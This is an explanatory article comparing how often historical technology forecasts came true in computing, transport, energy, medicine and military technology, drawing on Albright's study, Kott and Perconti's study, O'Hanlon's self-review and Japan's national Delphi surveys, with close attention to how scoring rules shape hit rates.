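# How the accuracy of technology forecasts differs between computing, energy, transport and medicine

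## What does it mean to say that one field is forecast better than another?

Researchers who check old technology forecasts have often found that those about computing and communications came true more often than those about transport, energy or medicine. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found such a gap in a well-known list of forecasts from 1967, and some later studies of other forecasts suggest a similar gap.

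A technology forecast is a prediction about a useful machine, material, technique or process. The definition in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) covers predictions of whether and when someone will invent it, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. Governments use such forecasts to decide which research to fund, and companies use them to decide what to build. People had made them for decades before the Second World War, but forecasting became an organised discipline only after the war, largely because the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. In 1945 a committee under Theodore von Kármán surveyed such technologies for the Army Air Forces in *Toward New Horizons*. The RAND Corporation, founded a few years later to assist the Air Force, made forecasting part of its work.

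RAND also developed the Delphi survey, the source of many of the old forecasts that researchers have since checked. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, so that one forceful person can't sway the rest as might happen in a meeting, and they give their reasons. The organisers then send back a summary of the answers and ask whether anyone wants to change their mind. They stop after a set number of rounds (at least two), or once the answers settle, and usually report the median. An early RAND survey, published in 1964, asked experts to name scientific breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Critics object that the push towards consensus can suppress a minority view worth hearing.

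### What a forecast can be about

Some forecasts are about a measured quantity, such as a cost or a speed. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1977 forecast that the average car in the United States would travel 27 to 29 miles on a gallon of fuel in 2000. Anyone who can find the actual figure for 2000 can check the forecast.

A capability forecast is a prediction that something will be technically possible, or that someone will have demonstrated it. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) treated 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 as capability forecasts. They counted a forecast as entirely true if a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. They ignored how many armies had bought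 the system because armies often delay fielding a new weapon until they need it, so the number in service reflects politics as much as engineering.

An adoption forecast is a forecast that a technology will be in common use. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project that Kott and Perconti describe, asks in what year a technology will reach a 30% adoption level in industrialised countries. To answer correctly, a forecaster has to be right about the engineering and also about prices, rival products and what people will want. Odlyzko (2010), in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, considers this human factor the main difficulty in technology forecasting. Forecasting a technology's effects on society seems harder than forecasting the technology itself. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared the two kinds of prediction made by Americans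 and found those about effects significantly less accurate.

Old forecasts are often unclear about what they predict. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964 that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands of people or for billions. A medical forecast from the same year, that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, is also ambiguous. It could refer to a single universal vaccine or to the wide delivery of several ordinary ones.

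### One forecast, several verdicts

The usual measure of forecasting success is the hit rate, the share of a set of forecasts judged to have come true. Suppose someone had written in 1960, "There will be home video calls by 1990." The forecast is invented, but the events a judge would have to weigh are real. Its horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it names, is thirty years. To include it in a hit rate, a judge has to decide whether it came true.

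It did well as a capability forecast. The American telephone company AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964. Commercial service began on 30 June 1970, when the mayor of Pittsburgh used one to call the chairman of the aluminium company Alcoa, according to Young (2020) in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*. Each set needed three telephone lines, but a customer could have one at home. Touyarot, Marc and de Panafieu (1986) report in *First Lessons From The Biarritz Trial Network* that by the mid-1980s a trial fibre network in Biarritz, in south-west France, offered video telephony to 1,500 subscribers.

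It failed badly as an adoption forecast. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* records that AT&T's own officials forecast 100,000 Picturephone subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. A year after the launch, there were 33 sets in all of Pittsburgh. Forty years after the launch, Pew Research Center's *Video Calling and Video Chat* (2010) found that 19% of American adults had ever tried a video call, online or on a mobile phone. Video calling looks common by April 2021, when 81% of adults said they had made video calls since the pandemic began, according to Pew Research Center's *The Internet and the Pandemic*.

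Judges must also decide how to score forecasts that come partly true. A forecast is fully realised if everything in it has happened, and partially realised if only some of it has, or if it has happened only on a generous reading. In the 1980s, according to Discover (1992), Sony and Mitsubishi sold inexpensive videophones that plugged into the wall, but they sent only black-and-white still pictures, and callers had to stop talking while a picture went through. A strict judge would give a forecast of home video calls no credit for these machines, while a lenient one might give it half a point.

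The last choice is the time window, which is how far from the named date an event may fall and still count as a hit. In January 1992 AT&T launched a videophone that sent moving colour pictures over an ordinary telephone line and cost $1,499 (Los Angeles Times, *AT&T Video Phone Premieres*, 1992). If this is the machine that the forecaster had in mind, the forecast was two years out, which is a miss under a strict deadline. But *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) allowed an error of 30% of the horizon in either direction. For a thirty-year forecast that is nine years, so anything from 1981 to 1999 would count as a hit, including the 1992 telephone.

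That rule has some odd effects. If someone had written the same sentence in 1985, the horizon would have been five years and the window only eighteen months either side, so the 1992 telephone would have been a miss. The window also excludes events that come early. The Pittsburgh service began twenty years before 1990, so the forecast is correct if a judge reads "by 1990" literally but a miss if the judge takes 1990 as the predicted date.

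| What "home video calls" means | When it happened | Verdict with 1990 as a deadline | Verdict with a window of nine years either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial service that a household could buy | 1970 | Hit | Miss, too early |
| A telephone that sends moving pictures over an ordinary line | 1992 | Miss | Hit |
| Use by at least 30% of adults | Between 2010 and 2021 | Miss | Miss |

The results of real studies also depend on the scoring method. Kott and Perconti had assessors give each forecast 0 if it was not true at all, about a quarter if it was somewhat true, and a half, about three quarters or 1 if it was truer still. The 81 forecasts averaged 0.76. When they instead counted every forecast that scored at least a half, 66 of the 81 passed, or 81%. They also asked whether each forecast had pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still attracting investment, and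 at least 72 passed, or 89%. This last standard is much more lenient, since a forecast of a weapon that nobody has managed to build can pass. It makes some sense if the purpose of a forecast is to steer research money. The National Research Council takes a similar view, and would call a forecast successful if the decisions based on it turned out better than they would have without it. But a forecast can meet either standard without coming true.

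The choice matters even more in Japan. The science ministry runs a large Delphi survey every five years, looking thirty years ahead, and assessors later grade the topics as realised, partly realised or not realised. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the grades for each early survey after about twenty years. For the second survey, 21% of topics were fully realised and another 63% partly realised. The hit rate is therefore 21% or 84%, depending on whether partly realised topics count as hits.

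There is little reason to expect a lenient rule to raise every field's score by the same amount. Each Japanese topic concerns one of four stages: explaining a phenomenon, developing a technology, putting it to practical use, or widespread use. The institute notes that topics about widespread use depend on social conditions and are hard to judge, so assessors often settle on "partly realised". A field with many topics about widespread use would therefore gain more than others from a rule that gives credit for partial realisation.

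### Technologies that nobody forecast

A hit rate is the fraction of forecasts that came true, so it does not change when an important technology arrives that nobody forecast.

Two imaginary fields have ten forecasts each. In the first, eight come true, but forty other important developments occur that nobody forecast. In the second, five come true, and only one important development was not forecast. The first field has the higher hit rate, 80% against 50%, but its forecasters foresaw only eight of its forty-eight important developments (about 17%), while those in the second foresaw five of six (about 83%). Which field was forecast better depends on what the forecasts are for. An investor choosing among projects already proposed might care about the hit rate, while a general staff worried about being surprised by an enemy would care more about what was missed.

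Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their own study leaves out technologies that nobody predicted, which they call false negatives. They think this is perhaps a far more serious limitation than the vagueness of the old forecasts or the subjectivity of the assessors, and say it is common in the literature on technology forecasting. The omission is understandable, because old forecasts can be listed and counted, but nobody has a complete list of the technologies that might have been foreseen, and two historians would draw up different ones.

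The omission may well make computing in particular look better forecast than it is. Odlyzko's list of technologies whose success surprised the public, and sometimes even their inventors and promoters, includes computers and mobile telephones as well as cars and railways. Forecasts about computing and communications could have an excellent hit rate even if forecasters overlooked more there than in any other field.

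### More accurate in what sense?

So far "accurate" has mostly meant that the predicted event happened. People also use the word to mean that the predicted date was close to the actual one, or that the forecaster's confidence was justified. A forecast can be accurate in one of these senses but not in another.

Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods and found that expert forecasts had the largest number of events that had occurred, while quantitative forecasts did best when the timing also had to be right. They concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Fields could differ in the same way. If nearly everything forecast in one field arrives, but fifteen years late, and only half of what was forecast in another arrives, but on schedule, there is no single answer to which field was forecast better. A hit-or-miss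 count with a deadline is of little help here because it treats an event that came a year late the same as one that never came.

Calibration is a separate measure from accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the things given a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Muehlhauser points out that a record of 50% correct is good for someone who claimed to be 50% sure each time but poor for someone who claimed to be 90% sure. The list that Albright checked is a rough example. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who compiled it, wrote that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95% of its hundred forecasts. Albright's judges thought about 45% came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though their book leaves unclear how far they meant to predict anything. Part of the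 argument rests on a second, shorter list of innovations that they called less likely. They put the odds on those at about even, give or take a factor of five, which means chances between 17% and 83%. If the main list was more likely than that, each item on it should have had a chance above 83%. Even the computing and communications forecasts, of which about 80% came true, fell slightly below that level.

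Comparisons between fields usually measure whether the forecast events happened. Albright's judges rated whether each innovation had materialised by 2000, Kott and Perconti's assessors whether each system would exist by 2020, and the Japanese assessors whether each topic had been realised by the time they looked. Fye and colleagues partly measure timing as well, because they count a forecast as a hit only if the event happened within a window around the predicted date. Calibration usually can't be measured for old forecasts, because forecasters seldom gave probabilities. Muehlhauser found that many long-range forecasting exercises did not mention confidence, and that the rest tended to use words like "possibly" and "likely", which readers interpret very differently. So when a study reports that computing was forecast better than transport, it normally means that judges thought a larger share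 of the computing items had happened by the date of the check. That share also depends on how hard the items were.

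## Did computing forecasts really come true more often?

Computing forecasts came true more often in the two studies that compare fields most directly. Albright's judges thought that about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list had come true by 2000, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. Kott and Perconti found a narrower gap among forecasts of military technology for 2020. Forecasts about gathering and handling information had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Both gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, but they come from small panels grading loosely worded statements. One of the military forecasters later graded a related set of predictions and got the opposite ranking.

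### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The list comes from *The Year 2000*, a book in which Kahn and Wiener brought together five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn co-founded in 1961. The list names a hundred technical innovations that they called "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. Some are fairly definite, such as direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, but others are very vague, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

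Albright gave the list to eight people with experience across a range of sciences, in industry and in universities. According to Muehlhauser, each judge independently graded every forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true. A 3 meant that the innovation might still occur, a 4 that the forecast was just wrong, and a 5 that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright averaged the eight grades and counted a forecast as correct if the average was 2 or lower.

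About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. Albright grouped them into nine fields: infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication met the standard, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields.

Albright's result supports the claim that computing was forecast better than transport or medicine, but the comparison with energy needs other evidence because energy is not one of the nine fields.

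The overall figure gives a rough hit rate for the other eight fields combined. If computing and communications made up 15 of the hundred forecasts, their 80% hit rate means 12 hits, which leaves 33 hits among the other 85 forecasts, or 39%. If they made up 25, the rate for the other fields would be 33%. Either way, a computing forecast was about twice as likely to come true as one from another field.

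Chance would seldom produce a lead as large as computing's. For a field chosen in advance, with 15 forecasts, a gap this large from the rest of the list would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. But any of the nine fields could have come top, so a few times in a hundred is a fairer estimate. The rates for individual fields are much less reliable. With a hundred forecasts across nine fields, each field has about eleven on average, so changing one verdict moves a typical field's rate by about nine percentage points.

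The four best-rated forecasts were:

- cheap, high-capacity communication at every scale from the home to the whole world
- pervasive business use of computers
- direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers
- many applications for lasers and masers (a maser is the microwave equivalent of a laser)

The four worst-rated were:

- human hibernation for hours or days
- human hibernation for months or years
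- nuclear explosives for purposes such as mining and power generation
- cheap and reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles

Some of these forecasts were bolder than others. Many companies already had computers in 1967, but no human had ever been put into hibernation. Muehlhauser points out that the list has no baseline, such as a 1967 poll of experts on how likely each innovation was. Without one, it is hard to say which hits would have surprised an informed reader at the time.

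Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95% of their forecasts to come true. Their computing forecasts fell 10 to 15 points short of that, and the other forecasts on their list fell short by 50 points or more. Muehlhauser compares the two men with untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70 to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. By that comparison, Kahn and Wiener were about as overconfident as untrained people on computing, and far more overconfident on everything else.

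On a more charitable reading, Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that each innovation had "a great likelihood" of arriving, which Muehlhauser translates as a chance of perhaps 65 to 90%. If so, their confidence was about right for computing but still much too high for the other fields. Muehlhauser thinks the book's disclaimers about prediction apply to its broad scenarios and not to its list of innovations, which seems reasonable because Kahn and Wiener called the innovations "very likely".

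### How the averaging could change a verdict

Albright's scale combines whether an innovation exists with how impressive it was to foresee it. If seven of the eight judges think an innovation has materialised and give it a 2, but the eighth thinks it hasn't and gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast counts as wrong. If four judges give it a 1 and four give it a 3, the average is 2 and the forecast counts as correct, even though half the panel thinks the innovation hasn't materialised.

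The rule therefore favours forecasts that impressed some of the judges. This may have helped computing, because the internet and mobile phones were changing daily life when the panel looked back, but that is a guess. Muehlhauser notes that averaging grades of this kind is technically inappropriate, since the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4, but doubts that averaging changed the broad result. The judges differed greatly in how many of the hundred innovations they thought had occurred. They agreed most on plainly worded forecasts and least on ambiguous ones.

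### Other readings of the same list

At least three other people have checked Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (1998), the economist Paul Krugman counted about a third of the hundred as having occurred, mainly in information processing. None of the 25 innovations on the shorter, "less likely" list had happened. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the list after reading Albright's paper, partly to find out why the hit rate was so low. He judged that 49% had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% were close. Estimates of this one list's hit rate therefore range from about 33% to 49%, or to 74% if near misses count.

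Computing's lead over other fields seems steadier than the overall success rate. Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be*, found a similar split in the Hudson Institute's 1967 forecasts. Kay credited the forecasters with predicting high-speed data processing, real-time banking systems, fax machines and pagers. In transport, they had expected personal flying platforms, giant supersonic jets and interplanetary travel, hardly any of which had arrived.

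Kay also covers energy, which is not a separate field among Albright's nine. The forecasters expected new ways of generating electricity, such as magnetohydrodynamic power (which draws current from a hot, electrically conducting gas moving through a magnetic field), and a large expansion of nuclear power. They also expected vehicles to run on batteries or fuel cells. When Kay wrote, most electricity still came from fossil fuels and cars still ran on petrol.

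Neither Krugman nor Kay counted how many forecasts came true in each field. Both were arguing that technological progress outside electronics had been disappointing, so they had a reason to notice this pattern. Some of the forecasts Kay listed as failures were only late. Battery-powered cars and effective drugs for controlling appetite are common now, though neither was in 2000.

The two economists also disagree about one of the most important computing forecasts. Krugman wrote that Kahn had predicted home computers that most people would use to search databases and communicate. Kay thought the forecasters had missed the personal computer, because they imagined people at home using terminals connected to a huge central machine. Whether the forecast counts as correct depends on whether it is judged by what people can do at home or by the kind of machine they use.

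Krugman could not think of any important technology since 1967 that was missing from Kahn and Wiener's list. If he is right, they deserve credit that a hit rate doesn't give them, because it doesn't measure omissions, though Kay would count miniaturisation as one. Krugman's own forecasts in the same article show how badly an informed person could still misjudge computing. He predicted, for example, that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

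### Forecasts of the weapons of 2020

Kott and Perconti had a clearer standard than Albright and drew on several forecasters. They searched work published between 1990 and 2000 for forecasts of military technology in 2020 and chose five sources: a news-magazine article, a think-tank report, a project by US Army officers, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a novel by Ralph Peters, then an Army intelligence officer. O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 statements, more than any other source. They had 81 statements after merging similar ones.

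They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as anything that concerned only navies or air forces. They also dropped statements too vague to grade, such as one about the "growing role of information". When a forecaster had written that something was possible if research went well, they graded the forecast as a plain statement that it would exist, so forecasters got no credit for being careful about uncertainty.

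Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as having come true if a complete system had passed its tests, which is level 8 on the US Defense Department's nine-level scale of technology readiness. Level 9 requires success in real missions.

Kott and Perconti's ten assessors were senior civilian scientists working for the US Army, all with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience. Each graded only the statements within their own expertise, which produced 637 grades, or about eight per statement. The forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, for example, got six grades of 1, one of 0.7 and one of 0. In such cases Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than the average, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the subject best and to clear published evidence.

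They sorted the statements into seven categories. They called the first three in this table informational, and the other four are physical.

| Category | Number of statements | Average accuracy | Example of a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 | Cameras will see in bad weather, day or night |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 | Viruses will destroy distant computers through a network |
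| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 | Commanders will direct attacks by clicking on icons |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 12 | 0.75 | A mortar round will be precision guided |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 | Uniforms will protect against chemical and biological agents |
| Platforms (vehicles, aircraft and other carriers) | 19 | 0.66 | An exoskeleton will serve as personal armour |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 9 | 0.50 | An electromagnetic gun will operate on an aircraft |

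The 38 informational statements had a mean accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 physical ones. To test the difference, Kott and Perconti treated every statement as a pass or a fail, which loses little information because 71 of the 81 scored either 0 or 1. If a pass means at least half true, 36 of the 38 informational statements passed (95%), compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones (70%). If the two kinds were equally easy to forecast, chance would produce a gap that large about four times in a thousand (P = 0.0044).

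They then required a statement to be more than half true. The figures became 32 of 38 (84%) and 27 of 43 (63%), and the probability rose to about one in thirty (P = 0.035). The difference is still significant by the usual standard of one in twenty, but much less impressive. The change comes from only seven statements that had scored exactly one half.

### How much weight the military result can bear

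Both probabilities assume that the 81 statements are independent, but many clearly aren't. Three separate forecasts were that commanders would see every enemy vehicle on a screen, would direct attacks by clicking on targets, and would stay linked to the shared picture while moving. All three are likely to come true if armies build good battlefield networks. The same problem affects Albright's list, where a single correct expectation that electronics would become cheap could have produced several hits. Forecasters may therefore have been right about quite a small number of separate things in computing.

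Kott and Perconti also seem to have formed their two groups after seeing each category's average. This usually makes a significant result less convincing, because a researcher who has seen the scores can always find some division that separates the high ones from the low ones. But Albright had already reported a similar division in a different set of forecasts, which gave Kott and Perconti a reason to try this one.

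The boundary between the groups is also debatable. The cyber and electronic warfare category includes an electromagnetic pulse weapon, a high-power microwave weapon and a jammer that destroys enemy electronics, which seem at least as physical as informational. Because the category averaged 0.94, all three forecasts must have been about half true or better. Moving them to the physical group would reduce the gap in pass rates only from 25 percentage points to 23.

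Weapons used against targets in direct view scored low partly because the category includes forecasts that contradict each other. One was that an aircraft's laser would be able to destroy other aircraft, and another was that neither ground nor air platforms would have laser weapons. There is a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. Both forecasts in a pair can't be entirely true, so with nine statements the category could never have scored above about 0.78. This doesn't make the weapons any easier to forecast, but the score would have been different if Kott and Perconti had drawn on only one side of the argument.

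Kott and Perconti published their results in 2018, so the assessors graded forecasts for 2020 before the deadline, and a few of the forecasts were really about 2025. Waiting longer could have widened or narrowed the gap between the two groups. The physical group had more to gain, since it had 13 failures that might have become successes and the informational group had only two. But several physical forecasts were that something would not happen, for example that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s, and extra time could only have hurt those.

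All ten assessors worked for the same employer, and both authors held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory. People who plan military research may share ideas about what counts as a working system. The assessors could also use only published information about secret or half-secret programmes. A panel from several countries, or one that included people who use the equipment, might have applied a stricter standard.

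Both authors have since stood by the result. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) repeated the averages of 87% and 65%, and added that the forecasts were about qualitative features. For example, a forecast that some tank munitions will be laser-guided does not specify how far they will fly or how much armour they will penetrate. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, written for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the overall accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

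### A forecaster who graded his own work

The ranking changes for forecasts of how fast a technology will advance. In 2000, O'Hanlon predicted whether progress in 29 areas of military technology would be moderate, high or revolutionary over the period to 2020. Moderate meant an improvement of at most a few tens of percent, high meant perhaps 50 to 100%, and revolutionary meant being able to do important things that had been impossible before. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, reviewed these predictions and gave each area a revised grade.

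O'Hanlon's original grade was right for 8 of the 10 areas related to projectiles, propulsion and platforms, but for only 2 of the 4 related to computers and communications. It was also right for 4 of 7 types of sensor and 5 of 8 other kinds of weapon. If sensors are grouped with computing, as Kott and Perconti grouped them, O'Hanlon was right about 6 of 11 informational areas (55%) and 13 of 18 physical ones (72%).

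The sample is tiny, the grades are subjective, and O'Hanlon was marking his own work. Even so, the grades help explain the reversal. Jet engines and ships looked predictable because they changed little, which takes no great skill to forecast. O'Hanlon had expected only moderate progress in 19 of the 29 areas, including ships, armour, fuels and jet engines, and he was right about 17 of them. All eight of his predictions of high progress were wrong. Seven areas, including radio and laser communications, moved more slowly than he expected, and robotics moved faster. Predicting moderate progress in every area would have matched 24 of the 29 revised grades, compared with O'Hanlon's 19.

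O'Hanlon correctly predicted revolutionary progress in computer hardware and software, but did not adequately foresee how vulnerable computers would make the armed forces that relied on them. O'Hanlon thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period. Kott and Perconti's list includes forecasts of computer viruses and cyberattacks, which the assessors rated highly, but those forecasts came mainly from authors other than O'Hanlon.

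### A gap without an agreed cause

Fye and colleagues found that forecasting method and horizon both significantly affected accuracy. Within each of the two main studies, though, the horizon was nearly the same for every field. Kahn and Wiener forecast 33 years ahead on every topic, from computers to hibernation, and nearly all the military forecasts were for 20 to 30 years ahead. Both lists also consisted mostly of expert judgement. Differences in horizon or method are therefore unlikely to explain much of either gap.

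Albright credits steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti write that the reasons for the gap are "far from obvious", but suspect that they lie in the nature and maturity of the technologies.

Some of Kott's later work makes it harder to accept that trends alone explain the difference. He compared weapons that fire directly at a target, from medieval bows to modern tanks, by the maximum kinetic energy they could deliver per unit of time and per unit of their own mass. This measure has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s. That is much slower than the progress of computer chips, but it is a fairly regular trend in a physical technology, and forecasts about such weapons scored lowest of all in the 2018 study.

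## What do Japan's national technology surveys show, field by field?

In Japan's national technology surveys, forecasts about information and communications were fully realised more often than those about medicine, and far more often than those about transport or energy. If partly realised forecasts also count as hits, medicine ranks above information and communications, but transport and energy stay near the bottom. The first five surveys contain 4,320 forecasts, far more than Kahn and Wiener's hundred or Kott and Perconti's 81. They also have a separate category for energy, which Albright's study lacked.

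### How the surveys work

The surveys began in 1971, and the twelfth ran from 2022 to 2024, according to NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024). NISTEP, the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, is a government research body that took over the work with the fifth survey, published in 1992. For each survey, expert panels draw up a list of short forecasts called topics, such as the development of an HIV vaccine. Other experts then say, in two rounds, how important each topic is and when they expect it to happen. The fifth survey had 1,149 topics and 2,385 responses, as reported by Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*

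The forecast date is the median of the second-round answers. The 1971 survey, for example, gave 2000 as the date for cloning laboratory animals from body cells. In the Japanese original of the article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), Yokoo takes that date to mean only that about half the experts thought such cloning possible in the long run. If the spread of the answers was a fair guide to the uncertainty, only about half of all topics should have happened by their forecast dates.

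About twenty years later, new panels grade the topics, and they can be generous in crediting those that are only partly realised. One 1971 topic covered fertilisation outside the body, growing a fetus outside the body and an artificial womb. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) lists it among the topics realised early, although only fertilisation outside the body had become a working technology by 1996.

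The panels don't compare the forecast year with the actual one because, as Yokoo explains, it is often hard to say when something happened. For example, the 1992 survey forecast a technique for inserting foreign genes at any chosen point on a human chromosome by 2008. NISTEP's *「科学技術予測調査の実施について」参考資料* (2018) dates the first gene-editing tool to 1996 and CRISPR, which made editing easy, to 2012. The forecast was twelve years too late or four years too early, depending on which tool counts. The grades avoid this problem, but a technology that arrived ten years behind schedule still gets full credit.

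### Results after twenty years

| Survey | Topics | Graded in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 656 | About 1995 | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The percentages come from the Institute for Future Engineering, except those for the second survey. The institute's figure of 63% for partly realised topics in that survey seems to be a mistake. NISTEP counted 114 topics as fully realised, 232 as partly realised and 203 as not realised, so 63% is the share that were fully or partly realised. The survey's hit rate on the lenient count is therefore almost certainly 63%, not the 84% implied by the institute's figures.

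With that correction, the lenient hit rate is fairly steady, between 63% and 71%. The strict rate fell from 28% to 10%.

The forecast dates look reasonable if partly realized topics are counted, but much too early if only fully realized ones are. In the second survey, 471 topics had forecast dates up to 1995, so all of them were due when the panels graded them. Because the forecasts were median dates, about half of the topics should have happened by then. By NISTEP's percentages, about 63% had at least partly happened, and only 22% had fully happened.

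The institute links the fall in full realisation to a change in the mix of topics. Topics about widespread use, which panels often grade as partly realised, rose from 19% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth. This can explain only a little of the fall, because even if no such topic was ever fully realised, the change would have lowered the strict rate only from 28% to about 25%.

Topics with early dates also became rarer. The institute classed 24% of the first survey's topics as short-term, compared with 2% of the fifth survey's. Topics with early dates are usually easier. In the first survey, according to NISTEP, 45% of the topics dated 1980 or earlier were fully realised by 1996, compared with 9% of those dated 1991 to 1995. Losing nearly all the short-term topics might have lowered the realisation rate by about five percentage points. Together the two changes account for perhaps eight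 of the eighteen points.

Some of the rest may be due to more demanding targets. The 1971 survey had a topic on solar cell materials that convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, and the panels graded it as realised. By 1987 the topic required the same efficiency from large sheets of amorphous silicon, a cheaper material, and the panels graded it as unrealised. Later panels may also have graded more strictly.

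The most recent grading, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), relied more on documents. It covered 1,596 topics, almost all from the sixth and seventh surveys. Researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles, then put doubtful cases to a network of experts. Specialists in each field settled the final grades. About 70% of the topics were at least partly realised. The set included 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier panels had graded as unrealised, so the rate for the others was between 67% and 77%, depending on how many of the 147 were now graded as realised. The lenient hit rate therefore seems to hold up when graders have to look for evidence.

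### The ranking by field

Yokoo describes in words, not numbers, how the fields ranked across all five surveys. Information and communications ranked high for fully realised topics. Environment, safety, health and life science ranked high when partly realised topics were included, and transport and energy ranked low. NISTEP published the numbers for the first two surveys as they stood in 1996.

| Field | Topics graded (first, second survey) | First survey: fully | First survey: fully or partly | Second survey: fully | Second survey: fully or partly |
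|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 105, 53 | 34% | 65% | 42% | 64% |
| Space | 23, 18 | 35% | 57% | 44% | 94% |
| Life science | –, 22 | – | – | 23% | 77% |
| Health and medical care | 83, 41 | 19% | 82% | 17% | 83% |
| Safety | –, 18 | – | – | 17% | 72% |
| Environment (pollution only in the first survey) | 20, 47 | 10% | 60% | 6% | 55% |
| Energy | 24, 21 | 13% | 25% | 14% | 24% |
| Transport | 20, 20 | 10% | 25% | 5% | 40% |
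| All topics | 588, 549 | 26% | 64% | 21% | 63% |

In the second survey, 22 of the 53 information topics were fully realised, compared with 4 of the 41 in transport and energy combined. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in a thousand. Information's lead over health on the strict count is less certain, but chance would produce one that large only once or twice in a hundred times in either survey. These estimates treat the topics as independent. Estimates from the two surveys can't simply be combined, because some topics appear in both, including one on a national network for emergency medicine.

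Space matched information on the strict count in both surveys, and 49% of the topics about new materials in the first survey were fully realised. A field close to computing, which NISTEP's report calls "software science", did very badly. Only 1 of its 27 topics in the second survey was fully realised, and another 5 were partly realised. Yokoo translates the name as "soft science", so the field may have covered much more than programming. Adding its topics to those in information lowers the strict rate from 42% to 29%, which is still about three times the rate for transport and energy. The lenient rate falls to 50%, below the average for all topics.

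The information field's high score on the strict count also depends on the kind of topic. The first survey divided the field into 65 topics about the technology itself and 40 about social and economic demands. Of the technology topics, 43% were fully realised, compared with only 20% of the others, which is almost the same as the 19% for health. According to Yokoo, low importance was less of an obstacle to realisation in this field than elsewhere. One topic in the second survey that was realised early was working from home "to a certain degree" by videophone and fax, which respondents had given an importance score of only 31 out of 100.

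Environment's good reputation must come from the later surveys or from later grading, because in 1996 it was below average on both counts. Health's lead on the lenient count is also weaker than it looks. NISTEP left out topics that were not due until after 1996, unless they had already at least partly happened, so a field got credit for early successes without being marked down for its other late-dated topics. In the second survey, this removed 17 of the 58 health topics but only 7 of the 60 information topics. If all of them are put back, the lenient rate is 59% for health and 57% for information. This comparison is harsh on health, since many of its topics were not yet due, but it suggests that the true gap is smaller than the 19 points in the table. Space drops from 94% to 53%, and transport and energy remain at the bottom, with 30% and 15%.

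### Early arrivals in life science

Medical and biological topics also look better forecast by some measures than by others, because many of them seem to have come early. In the 1992 survey, 46 life-science topics, nearly half of the field, had forecast dates of 2010 or later. According to Yokoo, 29 of these were at least partly realised by the end of 2009. Energy and space also had many distant dates, but only one or two topics in those fields came early. Thirteen topics in the survey came more than five years early, nine of them in life science or health.

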